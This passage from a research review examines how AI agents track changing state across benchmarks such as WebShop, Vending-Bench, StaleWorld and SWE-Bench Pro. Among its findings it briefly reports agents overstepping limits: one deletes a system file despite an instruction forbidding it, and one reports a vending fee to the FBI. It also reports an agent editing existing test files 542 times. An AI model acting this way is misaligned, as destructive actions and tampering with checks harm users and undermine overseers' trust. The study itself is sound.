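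Nearly all the improvement in WebShop remained with the new names, so training on trajectories does not inevitably cause the collapse AgentLM showed there. In SciWorld, much of the improvement disappeared. In ALFWorld, training raised the score slightly with the original names but lowered it with new ones.

To measure the preference for familiar names directly, the team offered each action under both its old name and a synonym. Their measure, Interface Reliance, is

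IR = exp[(1/*K*) Σₖ log((*o*ₖ + 1) ÷ (*s*ₖ + 1))],

where *o*ₖ and *s*ₖ are the numbers of times the agent used the old name and the synonym in task *k*, and *K* is the number of tasks. A value of 1 means no overall preference. In ALFWorld, two trained AgentLM models scored 15.5 and 9.9, while two models without the training scored 0.96 and 1.23. But in WebShop, the AgentLM models scored 1.00 and 0.93, even though replacing the names there had nearly eliminated AgentLM's success. An agent can therefore show no preference when both names are available and still fail when only the new one is.

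The score on the original interface can also hide changes during training. As Qwen3-8B trained on database tasks, its score with the original names rose at first while its scores with new names fell, and the gap later narrowed. A developer who watched only the original score could have stopped training before the gap narrowed, when the model depended more on the familiar names.

These results concern the names of actions, not the state of the environment. An agent that knew exactly which files it had moved could still issue an outdated command, and a snapshot policy could handle any set of names by reading the descriptions. The study is relevant to state tracking because it shows how training in one environment can raise a score without teaching an ability that carries over to a slightly altered version of it.

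### What a model already knows

A model may also be able to answer questions about a history from knowledge it gained in training. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a guessing game about Pokémon. In the recorded games, an agent looks up candidates and makes guesses. After each wrong guess, it learns which attributes match the hidden Pokémon and whether the hidden Pokémon's numerical values are higher or lower than the guess's. The tested model then reads the record and answers a question about it. In the hardest task, Intersection, it must combine all the clues to name the hidden Pokémon.

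A second version replaces every name and attribute with an abstract code such as "Item_84", so the logic of the game stays the same but knowledge about Pokémon no longer helps. On Intersection, GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30% to 40% on shorter records with the real names and close to zero with the codes. Fang and colleagues conclude that familiar associations had partly substituted for combining the clues. For example, a model that already knows which Pokémon have a certain ability can narrow the candidates without finding every relevant line in the record.

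This differs from a leaked answer because the model doesn't need to have seen the particular puzzle. However, abstract codes may be harder to read and tell apart than real names, so some of the drop could come from the format. Replacing the real names with invented but readable ones would help show how much.

Models also seem to do worse when a question requires them to search more text. In records of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 answered 68.2% of questions correctly when the evidence spanned about 540 tokens on average, but only 25.3% when it spanned about 11,400. The questions also differed in kind, so the amount of text may not explain the whole gap. Because the models answer questions about finished records, these scores measure how well they recompute facts from a history, not how well they act during a game.

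### A procedure for auditing a benchmark

Anyone using a benchmark as evidence of state tracking can combine these methods. The best first step is to check a sample of passes and failures by hand, because scoring errors would distort every later comparison.

An observation-only baseline can show which tasks an agent can pass without tracking state. The agent gets the task text and the current observation, but no earlier observations, actions, reasoning or notes. The model, step limit and amount of reasoning stay the same, and the agent attempts each task several times. If it regularly completes a task this way, success on that task is not evidence of tracking.

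Running an agent without its history doesn't show how it behaves with it, because the agent may track state even on tasks that don't require it. A failure without history also doesn't prove that the task needs it, since the agent may be weak or get stuck in a loop. CogAgent, which keeps no history, completed none of the tasks in MemGUI-Bench, including the 13 standard ones that aren't designed to test memory, so its failures aren't evidence that the other tasks need memory. A policy trained specifically to act on single observations would be a stronger baseline.

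Researchers can test whether an agent uses its history by stopping a run just before a decision and replacing the history with one that leads to the same screen but calls for a different action. If the agent's choice changes to match, it depends on the history. If the choice stays the same, the agent either ignored the difference or failed to work out what it meant.

Shuffling events is easier but less informative. In the four-lock example, the order of the announcements doesn't affect the final state of the locks, so an agent that tracks them perfectly should give the same answer after a shuffle. In other tasks, shuffling may produce an impossible record, such as one in which someone moves a file before it exists, and an agent may fail because the record makes no sense. The auditor should therefore use only changes for which a program can calculate the new correct action.

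A benchmark can test whether an agent uses history by pairing two versions of a task and requiring the agent to get both right. The versions should give the agent identical current observations, including the clock and any notifications, but require different actions. If an agent acts only on its current observation, its chances of acting correctly in the two versions add up to at most 100%, so its chance of getting both right in independent runs is at most 25%. With 100 independent pairs, such an agent would get 35 or more pairs right less than 2% of the time, so a score that high is good evidence that the agent used the history.

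An agent can earn such a score by carrying state forward or by recomputing it from the history. It could also rely on surface cues in the history, as the clipboard pairs show, so in some pairs the last value written down should be the wrong answer. Because the auditor chooses the pairs, the score doesn't measure how often such situations arise in real work.

**Renaming the interface** can test whether an agent relies on learned habits. The test replaces the names of actions with synonyms and, where the model may know the subject, replaces familiar entities with invented ones. It helps to test a model without the specialized training too, because the new names could make the task harder for every model. GPT-5-mini had no such training in Gu and colleagues' study, but its WebShop score still fell from 36.2 to 1.3 under one of the two renamings. A drop only in the trained model suggests learned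 habits. A stable score shows that the agent doesn't depend on those particular names, but it may still be acting on one screen at a time.

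## What agents do when their information has gone out of date

An agent that tracks state and an agent that repeats an old value act the same until the value changes. Suppose an agent reads on a shop's website that a lamp costs $40, and the shop then raises the price to $50. An agent that tracks state will use $50 once it has evidence of the change. An agent that follows a cue may keep using $40 because it is still in its context. Or it may use whichever price it saw most recently, which is correct if it has just reloaded the page but wrong if it has just opened last week's newsletter and seen the old price.

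What a wrong answer proves depends on how the change reached the agent:

- In an *announced* change, text in the context reports it, such as a message that the lamp now costs $50.
- In a *visible but unannounced* change, the context contains the new value but nothing points out that it is new. The agent's cart might list the lamp at $50.
- In a *silent* change, nothing in the context reveals it, and the agent would have to reload the page to find out.

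If a price changes silently, the agent's context is the same as if the price hadn't changed, so only announced and visible changes can show that an agent failed to track state. An agent that has the new information but still acts on the old has *lost an update*. After a silent change, the possible fault is a *missing check*, meaning that the agent didn't look again when it was worthwhile to do so.

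Some outdated actions reflect neither state tracking nor a response to cues currently in front of the agent. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes actions that were valid on the screen the agent saw but invalid by the time they were carried out, because the screen changed while the agent was reasoning. The paper's remedy is to have the harness control when to take a new screenshot and whether to cancel the action.

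### Announced changes

Even strong models sometimes fail to apply an update they have been told about. In *When Context Changes* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong answers about the current state even after they had finished reasoning, although they answered every matching question correctly when shown only the current state. The smaller models made the same kind of mistake when they moved a file after an announced toggle had made their note about its lock out of date.

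In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) built a benchmark of 40 questions to test how much an agent needs to be told when its information goes out of date. Each question requires combining facts from several text files. Before each run, a program replaced at least one of the facts with a plausible false one, such as a different year. The program restored the file after the agent had read the false version. The correct answer follows from the restored file, but the false sentence stays in the agent's context.

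In one condition, the agent got no notice. In another, an alert named the restored file but not what had changed. In a third, the agent had to view a comparison of the false and restored text before it could answer. In the last, a system called Concord replaced the outdated text in the agent's context or, if the difference was large, removed it and told the agent to read the file again. The table gives correct answers out of 40.

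| What the agent received | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert naming the file | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Comparison of the two versions | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Repaired context | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Original files throughout | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Without an alert, the agent is not told about the change, so the errors in the first row do not show that it lost track of an update it had received. With an alert, success depended on whether the agent checked again. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 tasks in which it reopened a file after an alert, but in only 6 of the other 22. Most of its errors therefore came from not checking again, although in 14 of those 22 tasks the alert came only when the agent was already trying to answer.

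The 2 to 9 errors that remained with the comparison are lost updates, because the agents had seen the restored text and could answer every question when the files never changed. Concord removed the conflict before the agents had to deal with it, so their perfect scores with a repaired context don't show that they can track changes. Concord also doesn't correct conclusions an agent has already drawn from the false text.

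Coding agents face more varied changes. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved each agent's work partway through a software task and had the agent continue from there twice, once undisturbed and once after a relevant change, such as a colleague editing the code or the user revising the goal. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the undisturbed continuations and 25% of the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1's success rate fell from 62% to 18%, and all 15 other systems also did worse after a change.

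The drop measures more than lost updates. A changed task can be harder, and a run counts as a success only if it passes every check, including checks that the agent preserved other people's work. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noticed and used an interface that a collaborator had just added, then removed the interface while fixing the original bug. The run failed, although all 39 original tests passed.

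For two of the twelve kinds of change, none of the 17 systems succeeded both with and without the change. One kind affected tools or login sessions, and the other required agents to replace an outdated observation with fresh evidence. Because every system scored zero, the checks may be too strict, and these results are weak evidence about any particular agent. The strongest models succeeded most often after changes, but they did not keep a larger share of the successes they had without changes. GPT-6 Astra kept 30%, and the weaker Kimi-K2.6 kept 35%.

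### Belief inertia

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent may see a knife on a countertop and then reason that it still needs to find one. The knife appears in the agent's observation, but no message points out that the situation has changed. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) attributes such mistakes to *belief inertia*, in which an agent keeps its earlier belief despite an observation that contradicts it.

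To measure a belief, the team added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as whether a key is in a box. They compared the scores, ℓ, that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. Since the wording of a question can favor one answer, they subtracted the difference they got without any history:

β = [ℓ_yes(*h*, *q*) − ℓ_no(*h*, *q*)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, *q*) − ℓ_no(∅, *q*)],

where *h* is the history, *q* is the question and ∅ is an empty history. If "yes" leads by 1 with the history and by 3 without it, β is −2, so the history has moved the model toward "no". The team then reversed the sign of β whenever the true answer was "no", so that a positive value always means a correct belief.

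One study collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning had overlooked a new observation. The agents had learned either by imitating recorded runs or by reinforcement learning. Before the action that led to the observation, their beliefs were close to neutral. After acting but before seeing the result, they held a strong, incorrect belief. The observation then moved that belief only slightly toward the truth, and the belief stayed wrong for both kinds of agent.

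The team selected cases in which the agent had overlooked the observation, so a wrong belief afterwards is not surprising. The error was already there before the observation arrived, which is more informative because it suggests that the agents had assumed a result for their own action and then held on to that assumption. The 100 cases don't show how often this happens.

When the researchers added a correct description of the environment to the history, the measured beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded more often. Part of the gain may come from the reminder, as in other tests that supply the state.

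Estimate-Verify-Update, a proposed remedy, makes the agent write down what it expected its last action to do, compare that with the observation, and revise a written account of the situation. This account replaces most of the history, so the agent relies on state carried from step to step. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld tasks that were not used in training.

| Model and method | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
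|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason and act | 47.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by imitation | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 70.8% | 79.1% |

The measured beliefs became correct on the 100 neglected observations. Extra reasoning alone probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's gain, since prompting it to reflect several times used more tokens and gave only 46.3%. But that gain is small, and the larger gains come from models with up to 3 billion parameters that had practised the method. The model also writes its "expectation" with the new observation already in the prompt, so it isn't a true forecast.

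Similar behavior appears in other benchmarks. *STT-Arena* (2026) describes agents that retry a blocked route instead of checking what has changed. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists undetected change as one type of failure in long runs.

### Repeating a call that used to work

An agent's earlier success can make it less likely to notice a visible change. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule an event in a simulated calendar that expected the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests". The agents received the updated tool definition before scheduling the next event, but they often wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted these requests, ignored the unknown field and stored the events without participants.

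Agents new to the service succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks when its documentation was complete. Agents with experience of the old version succeeded in only 49%, even when the tool definition they were given included the new field. These failures are lost updates, in which an agent keeps acting on the old version despite having the new information. One model noticed that a field was missing from the definition and used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

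Other changes in the study left the tool definition the same. For example, a priority of 1 might go from meaning the highest to meaning the lowest. The agent could discover this only by searching the documentation or by reading back what the service had stored. Experienced agents searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. When the documentation left out what the numbers meant, the success rate was 100% with valid experience, 63% with none and 23% with outdated experience.

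Even with complete documentation, a notice that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling agents to read the documentation raised success to 99% when the instruction was in the task message, but lowered it to 29% when the instruction was in the system prompt. Telling agents to read back the stored result raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. This took 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task, respectively, compared with about 3 for agents whose experience was still valid.

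Most of the six models were small or low-cost, and they differed widely. Qwen3.8-Flash read back the result after every write and nearly always recovered, while three others never did so when the documentation was complete.

### Tools that trade names

An agent may also get no sign of a change until it makes a mistake. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, so an agent had to learn by trial which one reads files or lists users. Each episode has five tasks. In one condition, seven of the tools swap names between tasks, and the agent isn't told. A *stale call* is an attempt to use a tool by its old name.

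Some models also ran with a persistent memory, a record of tools and procedures that the agent updated and the harness put into every prompt. The table covers 20 episodes per model in the condition with changing names.

| Model | Episodes completed | Stale calls per task (total) | Episodes completed with memory | Stale calls per task with memory (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 25% | 3.67 (165) | 40% | 2.05 (90) |
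| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 2.75 (77) | 100% | 2.77 (86) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% | 2.38 (93) | 60% | 2.76 (113) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 2.33 (70) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90% | 0.93 (28) | 95% | 0.44 (12) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0.83 (35) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0.00 (0) | Not tested | Not tested |

When a tool has moved to a different name, an agent's first call to the old name is reasonable, because nothing has yet revealed the change. If the agent calls the old name again after getting a response that doesn't fit, it has failed to update its information. In one task, Qwen kept calling a tool name that had once been used to search files but now returned empty results. After each failure, it supposed that the file's name was slightly different.

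The number of stale calls is a poor measure of tracking on its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash made none, but it never completed an episode, and an agent that gives up early has little chance to make a stale call. Memory raised the number of stale calls for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, slightly, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both completed more episodes with it. Their memory apparently kept some outdated names along with many useful ones.

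Frontier models recovered after tool names were reassigned, but mostly by trial and error. Suppose an agent calls the name that used to read files and finds that it now lists users. The agent should then check its record for the name that used to list users and try that next, because that name must now do something else. Repeating this step finds the file reader within six extra calls if the record is complete and up to date. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the next step in 11.0% of opportunities, compared with 10.8% for random choice. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 14.1%, compared with 10.6%.

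Both models took several times as many extra actions as the chain would have required. Neither had identified all 28 tools before the names first changed, so some chains would have had gaps. Sonnet 5 still completed every episode in this condition, though its stale calls and failure to use the chain slowed it down.

### Changes that only a fresh look reveals

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested computer-use agents on records that changed after the agent had read them. In the clinic task, the agent books an appointment using email, a calendar and a booking portal, and the location of a session changes during the booking. In the insurance task, the agent approves

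min(amount claimed − deductible, policy limit),

and the limit changes after the agent has opened the policy. If someone claims $900 with a $100 deductible, and the limit falls from $1,000 to $600, the right amount falls from $800 to $600.

The record changed in every condition of the main comparison. Only the information shown before the final decision differed.

| Task and model | Nothing extra shown | Reminder to check, with a link | Current value shown |
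|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

When Opus was shown nothing extra, it had no notice of the change, so its 16 failures at the clinic don't show that it ignored an update. Whether it should have checked depends on how often clinics move sessions at such short notice. The failures with a reminder are harder to excuse, because the page was one link away and the agent followed the link in only one of 16 runs.

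In the insurance task, Opus reopened the policy after the change in all ten runs without being shown anything extra, while Sonnet did so in one. The instructions refer to the policy in force at the time of approval, which is a reason to check it again, so Sonnet's failures were failures to check. The same wording may explain why Opus checked in this task but not in the clinic task. Gemini's five failures when it was shown the current policy could have come from continuing to use the old policy or from errors in the calculation.

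The samples are small, and Sonnet's improvement was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for all the tests in the paper. The harness gave the model only a short memo and its recent actions at each step, so the results may not apply to agents that keep their full history.

An agent's knowledge from training goes out of date too. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) asked agents with web search about people who had recently died or left office. They paired each direct question, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare was alive, with an indirect one, such as a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword. They kept an indirect question only if the model always recommended the person when it could not search.

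At high reasoning effort, nearly all the agents answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. With the models' own search tools, accuracy was a median of 27.5 percentage points lower on the indirect questions than on the direct ones. In most setups, more than three-quarters of the failures about deaths happened because the agent never searched to check whether the person was still alive, though one search would usually have been enough.

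Greater reasoning effort can help. At low effort, GPT-5.4 did not search at all for 58.5% of the indirect questions about deaths. At high effort, it searched for 97.5% of them and did better than every other model. But more searching is not enough if it misses the relevant fact. In *LiveGeo* (2026), which tests agents on geographic tasks in a changing world, agents observed fewer than 30% of the changes that mattered to their task, no matter how many queries they made.

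### Trusting, checking or solving again

An agent that never trusts old information has to repeat all its work. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, measured the trade-off between reusing old information and checking it again. In their benchmark, StaleWorld, an agent does the same task six times in simulated apps for payments, messages, music and notes. After the third time, a program changes a record that determines the right answer or action, without telling the agent. A paired version leaves the record alone, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the change.

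Suppose the agent has to repay a friend whose phone number it knows. The first time, it uses the contacts app to find the friend's payment account and saves the result. Later the number passes to someone else. The agent can *trust* its saved account and pay a stranger, *check* whether the number still belongs to the same contact, or *solve* the whole task again. The table shows results for Qwen3.8-27B on 700 tasks, averaged over the last three attempts. Its measure of resource use combines model calls, app calls and tokens.

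| Use of saved results | Success, record unchanged | Success, record changed | Cost per success, unchanged | Cost per success, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 83.4% | 18.4% | 82.8 | 379.1 |
| Check | 80.7% | 70.6% | 86.8 | 162.9 |
| Solve again | 72.4% | 68.9% | 206.7 | 219.3 |

On a subset of tasks that required actions, the trusting agent acted on the wrong target, for example by paying the wrong person, in 143 of 849 attempts after a change. The other two methods each did so once.

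The trusting agent makes errors because it doesn't check whether its information is still correct, but trusting worked slightly better than checking when nothing had changed. Based on these figures, trusting would have the higher success rate if fewer than about 5% of records had changed. StaleWorld changes the decisive record in every task of the changed version, so it can't show how often such records change in real use.

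A simple calculation shows when each choice makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the saved result is outdated, *V* the cost of checking it, *S* the cost of solving the task again and *L* the loss from acting on an outdated result. If reusing a saved result costs almost nothing, the expected costs are

- *pL* for trusting,
- *V* + *pS* for checking, because the agent solves the task again only if the check fails, and
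- *S* for solving again every time.

Suppose that, with effort and harm measured in the same units, checking a saved result takes 20 units and solving the problem again takes 200. If 1% of saved results are outdated, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would do more than 2,200 units of harm. An agent may therefore be reasonable to skip the check before answering a casual question, but probably not before making an irreversible payment. If 50% are outdated, the threshold falls to 240 units. Above 90%, solving the problem again without checking takes less effort on average than checking first.

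These formulas assume that the check is reliable and takes little work. In StaleWorld, Ren and Zhang wrote the checks for known types of task, and the checks cover only selected facts. For "Which song has the most plays?", the agent rechecks only the previous top songs, so it can miss one that jumps from far down the list. In a separate simulation, checking took about half as much work as solving the task again when the answer depended on one record, but saved nothing when it depended on a whole collection.

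*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) found that making agents refresh their observations raised success by 13.4 percentage points when those observations were outdated, but lowered it by 9.0 points when they were current. Most of the gain remained when the harness made the same query but hid the result from the agent, so an improvement after a refresh doesn't prove that the agent used the new information.

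## Failures in long runs and how well they can be predicted

Current agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This suggests that they track state, since an agent that lost track of which files it had changed, or which fixes had already failed, seems unlikely to finish such tasks.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, supplies the main evidence on task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the *50% time horizon*, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. METR estimated a horizon of 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 could solve some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. In November, METR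 (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

These tasks also seem to require remembering earlier steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

### State that the files record

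Software work leaves a record. The edited files contain the changes, the version history lists them in order, and a failing test shows what remains to be done. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes systems for multi-day tasks that keep event logs and checkpoints outside the model, so that an agent can resume after a crash. An agent in such a system can check the state of the work whenever it needs to, which fits the finding that most coding agents could do without their old command output.

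METR's tasks suit an agent that acts on cues in front of it, because they are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can check the result. The time horizon measures how long a person takes, not how many decisions the agent makes. According to METR, agents usually take fewer actions than people on the tasks they complete. A task that takes a person a day may therefore require few decisions from the agent that depend on something out of view.

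But the reply shows only that these agents could succeed without carrying much from step to step. They may still be tracking the state, since rereading files is a way of recomputing it. Files also leave things out, such as a user's spoken request to leave one folder alone.

A handover experiment would help decide whether agents track state or act on cues in front of them. Researchers would stop an agent halfway through a long task and give its files to a fresh copy of the same model, with the original instructions but no history. If the copy finishes as often as the original agent does when allowed to continue, the files held everything that mattered. If the original does better, its context contributed something, though this could be general familiarity with the code.

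The second comparison is a paired test, like those for benchmarks, in which two histories end in identical files but call for different actions. For example, in one history a colleague has reported that a database update already ran on the live server. METR's success rates include neither comparison, so they are compatible with both sides of the argument.

### A vending machine and a late delivery

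Records of long runs show what can go wrong when an agent doesn't check something it could have checked. An early example is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which models ran a simulated vending machine. The agent orders stock by email and tells a second agent to fill the machine when the goods arrive. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can write notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

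Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended with $476. The models' breakdowns usually began when an agent assumed, on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, that the goods had arrived, although they came later that day. A second agent then reported that there was nothing to stock. Checking again that afternoon would have solved the problem, but the agents often got sidetracked instead. In its shortest run, Sonnet decided that the business had failed, announced its closure and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

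The agent had the date in its context, so its first mistake was to treat an expected event as one that had happened. Backlund and Petersson also argue that the breakdowns are not explained by the context filling up. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the average day sales stopped and the average day the context filled up.

That correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, before its context filled on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. A model that uses few messages per simulated day will tend to fill its context later and stop selling later, so the correlation doesn't establish that full contexts caused the breakdowns. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the context had filled and the harness had started dropping old messages, so lost history may have contributed.

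The models in that study are long out of date. Vending-Bench 2 extends the task to a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each running one vending machine. *AutoVend* (2026) adds operations at individual sites and measures how performance changes with the size of the business and over time.

### Irrelevant history and longer sessions

A long run has more steps than a short one, more chances for the environment to change, and more text in the context. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, mainly varied the amount of text. They gave web agents subtasks that depended on information from earlier ones and inserted records of unrelated tasks in between, which produced contexts of 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. The success rates of Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and o4-mini fell from 40–50% to less than 10%. The agents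 failed mostly because they got stuck in loops or lost track of the original goal, and adding summaries of the relevant material helped only modestly.

The unrelated records did not change the facts the agents needed, so the drop reflects trouble finding or using old information rather than trouble applying updates. These models also date from 2025, and newer ones handle long sessions better.

Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, tested such sessions by running benchmark tasks one after another without clearing the agent's history. They ran up to 20 tasks in a row from GAIA2, which simulates a phone with email, contacts and a calendar, and up to 40 software issues in a row from the same project in SWE-Bench Pro. Before each software issue, the harness restored the correct version of the code but kept the conversation and the agent's own files. The team also ran every task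 separately, so a drop in performance over a sequence cannot be due to harder tasks late in the order.

On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 2 percentage points of their scores on separate tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell 5.9 points. All three had scored between 50.4% and 53.8% on separate SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so those scores did not indicate which model's performance would drop.

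Average scores also hid a loss of consistency. GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of issues it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. Consistency fell similarly in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set.

One cause of failure was visible in the agents' files. On the simulated phone, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. It reused the script in later tasks without checking for more contacts. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit and 86.7% with scripts that checked for remaining records. The comparison is observational, and agents that write careful scripts may be more careful in general. Still, it weakens the argument that files make memory unnecessary, because a file can also preserve a mistake.

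The agents also did less work in long sessions, writing 20% to 60% fewer tokens per task. On GAIA2, the reduction began with the second task, well before the context was full. Some of this reduction was efficient, since Opus and GPT-5.4 inspected fewer familiar files without losing accuracy. But DeepSeek began making broad edits early and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 when it did the tasks separately.

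All three models did worse on SWE-Bench Pro when the context window grew from 200,000 to a million tokens and sessions kept far more raw history. Summarizing more often caused different problems, because agents had to work out discarded information again.

Training made a much larger difference. Froger and colleagues trained Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, only on phone tasks and then tested it on software issues.

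| Training on phone tasks | Software issues solved separately | Solved in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| One task at a time, no earlier history | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| One task at a time, after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row, no earlier history | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Six tasks in a row, after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Practice with a long history accounts for most of the improvement. The fully trained model also ran tests more often, about 2.7 times per task in a sequence, up from 1.1. This suggests that much of the original gap came from how the model behaved with a long history rather than from a fixed limit on what it could keep track of. But Froger and colleagues did not separate outdated beliefs from reduced effort, poor summaries or damage the agent had done to its environment.

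### Sorting failures into classes

Another approach is to read failed runs and label what went wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* did this for 1,995 failures among 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, Linux systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. It uses seven classes:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, but the agent continues as if it had worked |
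| Instruction | The agent puts a block in the matching bowl when the task says "mismatching" |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every database table has a column for the creation date |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent deletes a system file, although an instruction still in its context forbids this |
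| History error accumulation | An early table lacks a filter, and every later analysis uses that table |
| Memory limitation | Earlier figures have dropped out of the context window |

Two experts labelled the same 40 failures. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.61. The formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. They therefore got 61% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A language model labelled the rest of the failures. Its agreement with one human on 40 failures was 0.84, which is higher than the agreement between the two experts but comes from a small sample.

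Planning errors were the largest class in every domain, from 37% of failures on Linux systems to 95% with the robot arms. Memory limitation accounted for 18% of GPT's failures and 2% of Claude's, while environment failures made up 33% of Claude's. (The captions for these figures name older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same numbers of runs.)

The study varied length by inserting necessary steps into a task or joining several tasks together. With the robot arms, GPT's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three levels. Claude's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. These robot tasks are weak evidence about tracking during a run, because the model wrote its whole plan before the arms moved and could not react to what happened.

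*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* concludes that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, but its published breakdowns are by domain and by model, not by length. The breakdowns also conflict, since one puts memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions together at 27.5% of all failures, while the figures for the two models imply about 15%. The study is therefore weak evidence about how the mix of causes changes with length, though it is good evidence that success falls sharply.

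### Forecasting from the length of a task

The simplest forecast treats every minute of a task as equally dangerous. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that this *constant-hazard model* could explain METR's early results. If an agent that has made no fatal mistake so far always has the same chance of making one in the next minute, its success rate on tasks of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*) = 2^(−*t* ÷ *T*₅₀),

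where λ is the hazard and *T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. Success halves each time the length grows by *T*₅₀, as with the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a horizon of 4 hours should succeed on 25% of 8-hour tasks and 71% of 2-hour tasks.

The model also gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. This is *T*₅₀ × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8), or about 0.32 × *T*₅₀, so the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times as long. The table compares this prediction with the METR data that Metavert compiled in October 2026. The last column is calculated from the other two.

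| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Every ratio is above 3.1, so success falls more gradually with length than it would under a single constant hazard. This would happen if tasks of the same length had different hazards. Errors in the estimates of how long people take would also flatten the curve.

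METR's results give direct evidence that an agent's success rate varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task in this range had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed in all six runs on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Something other than length must explain which of these tasks it can do.

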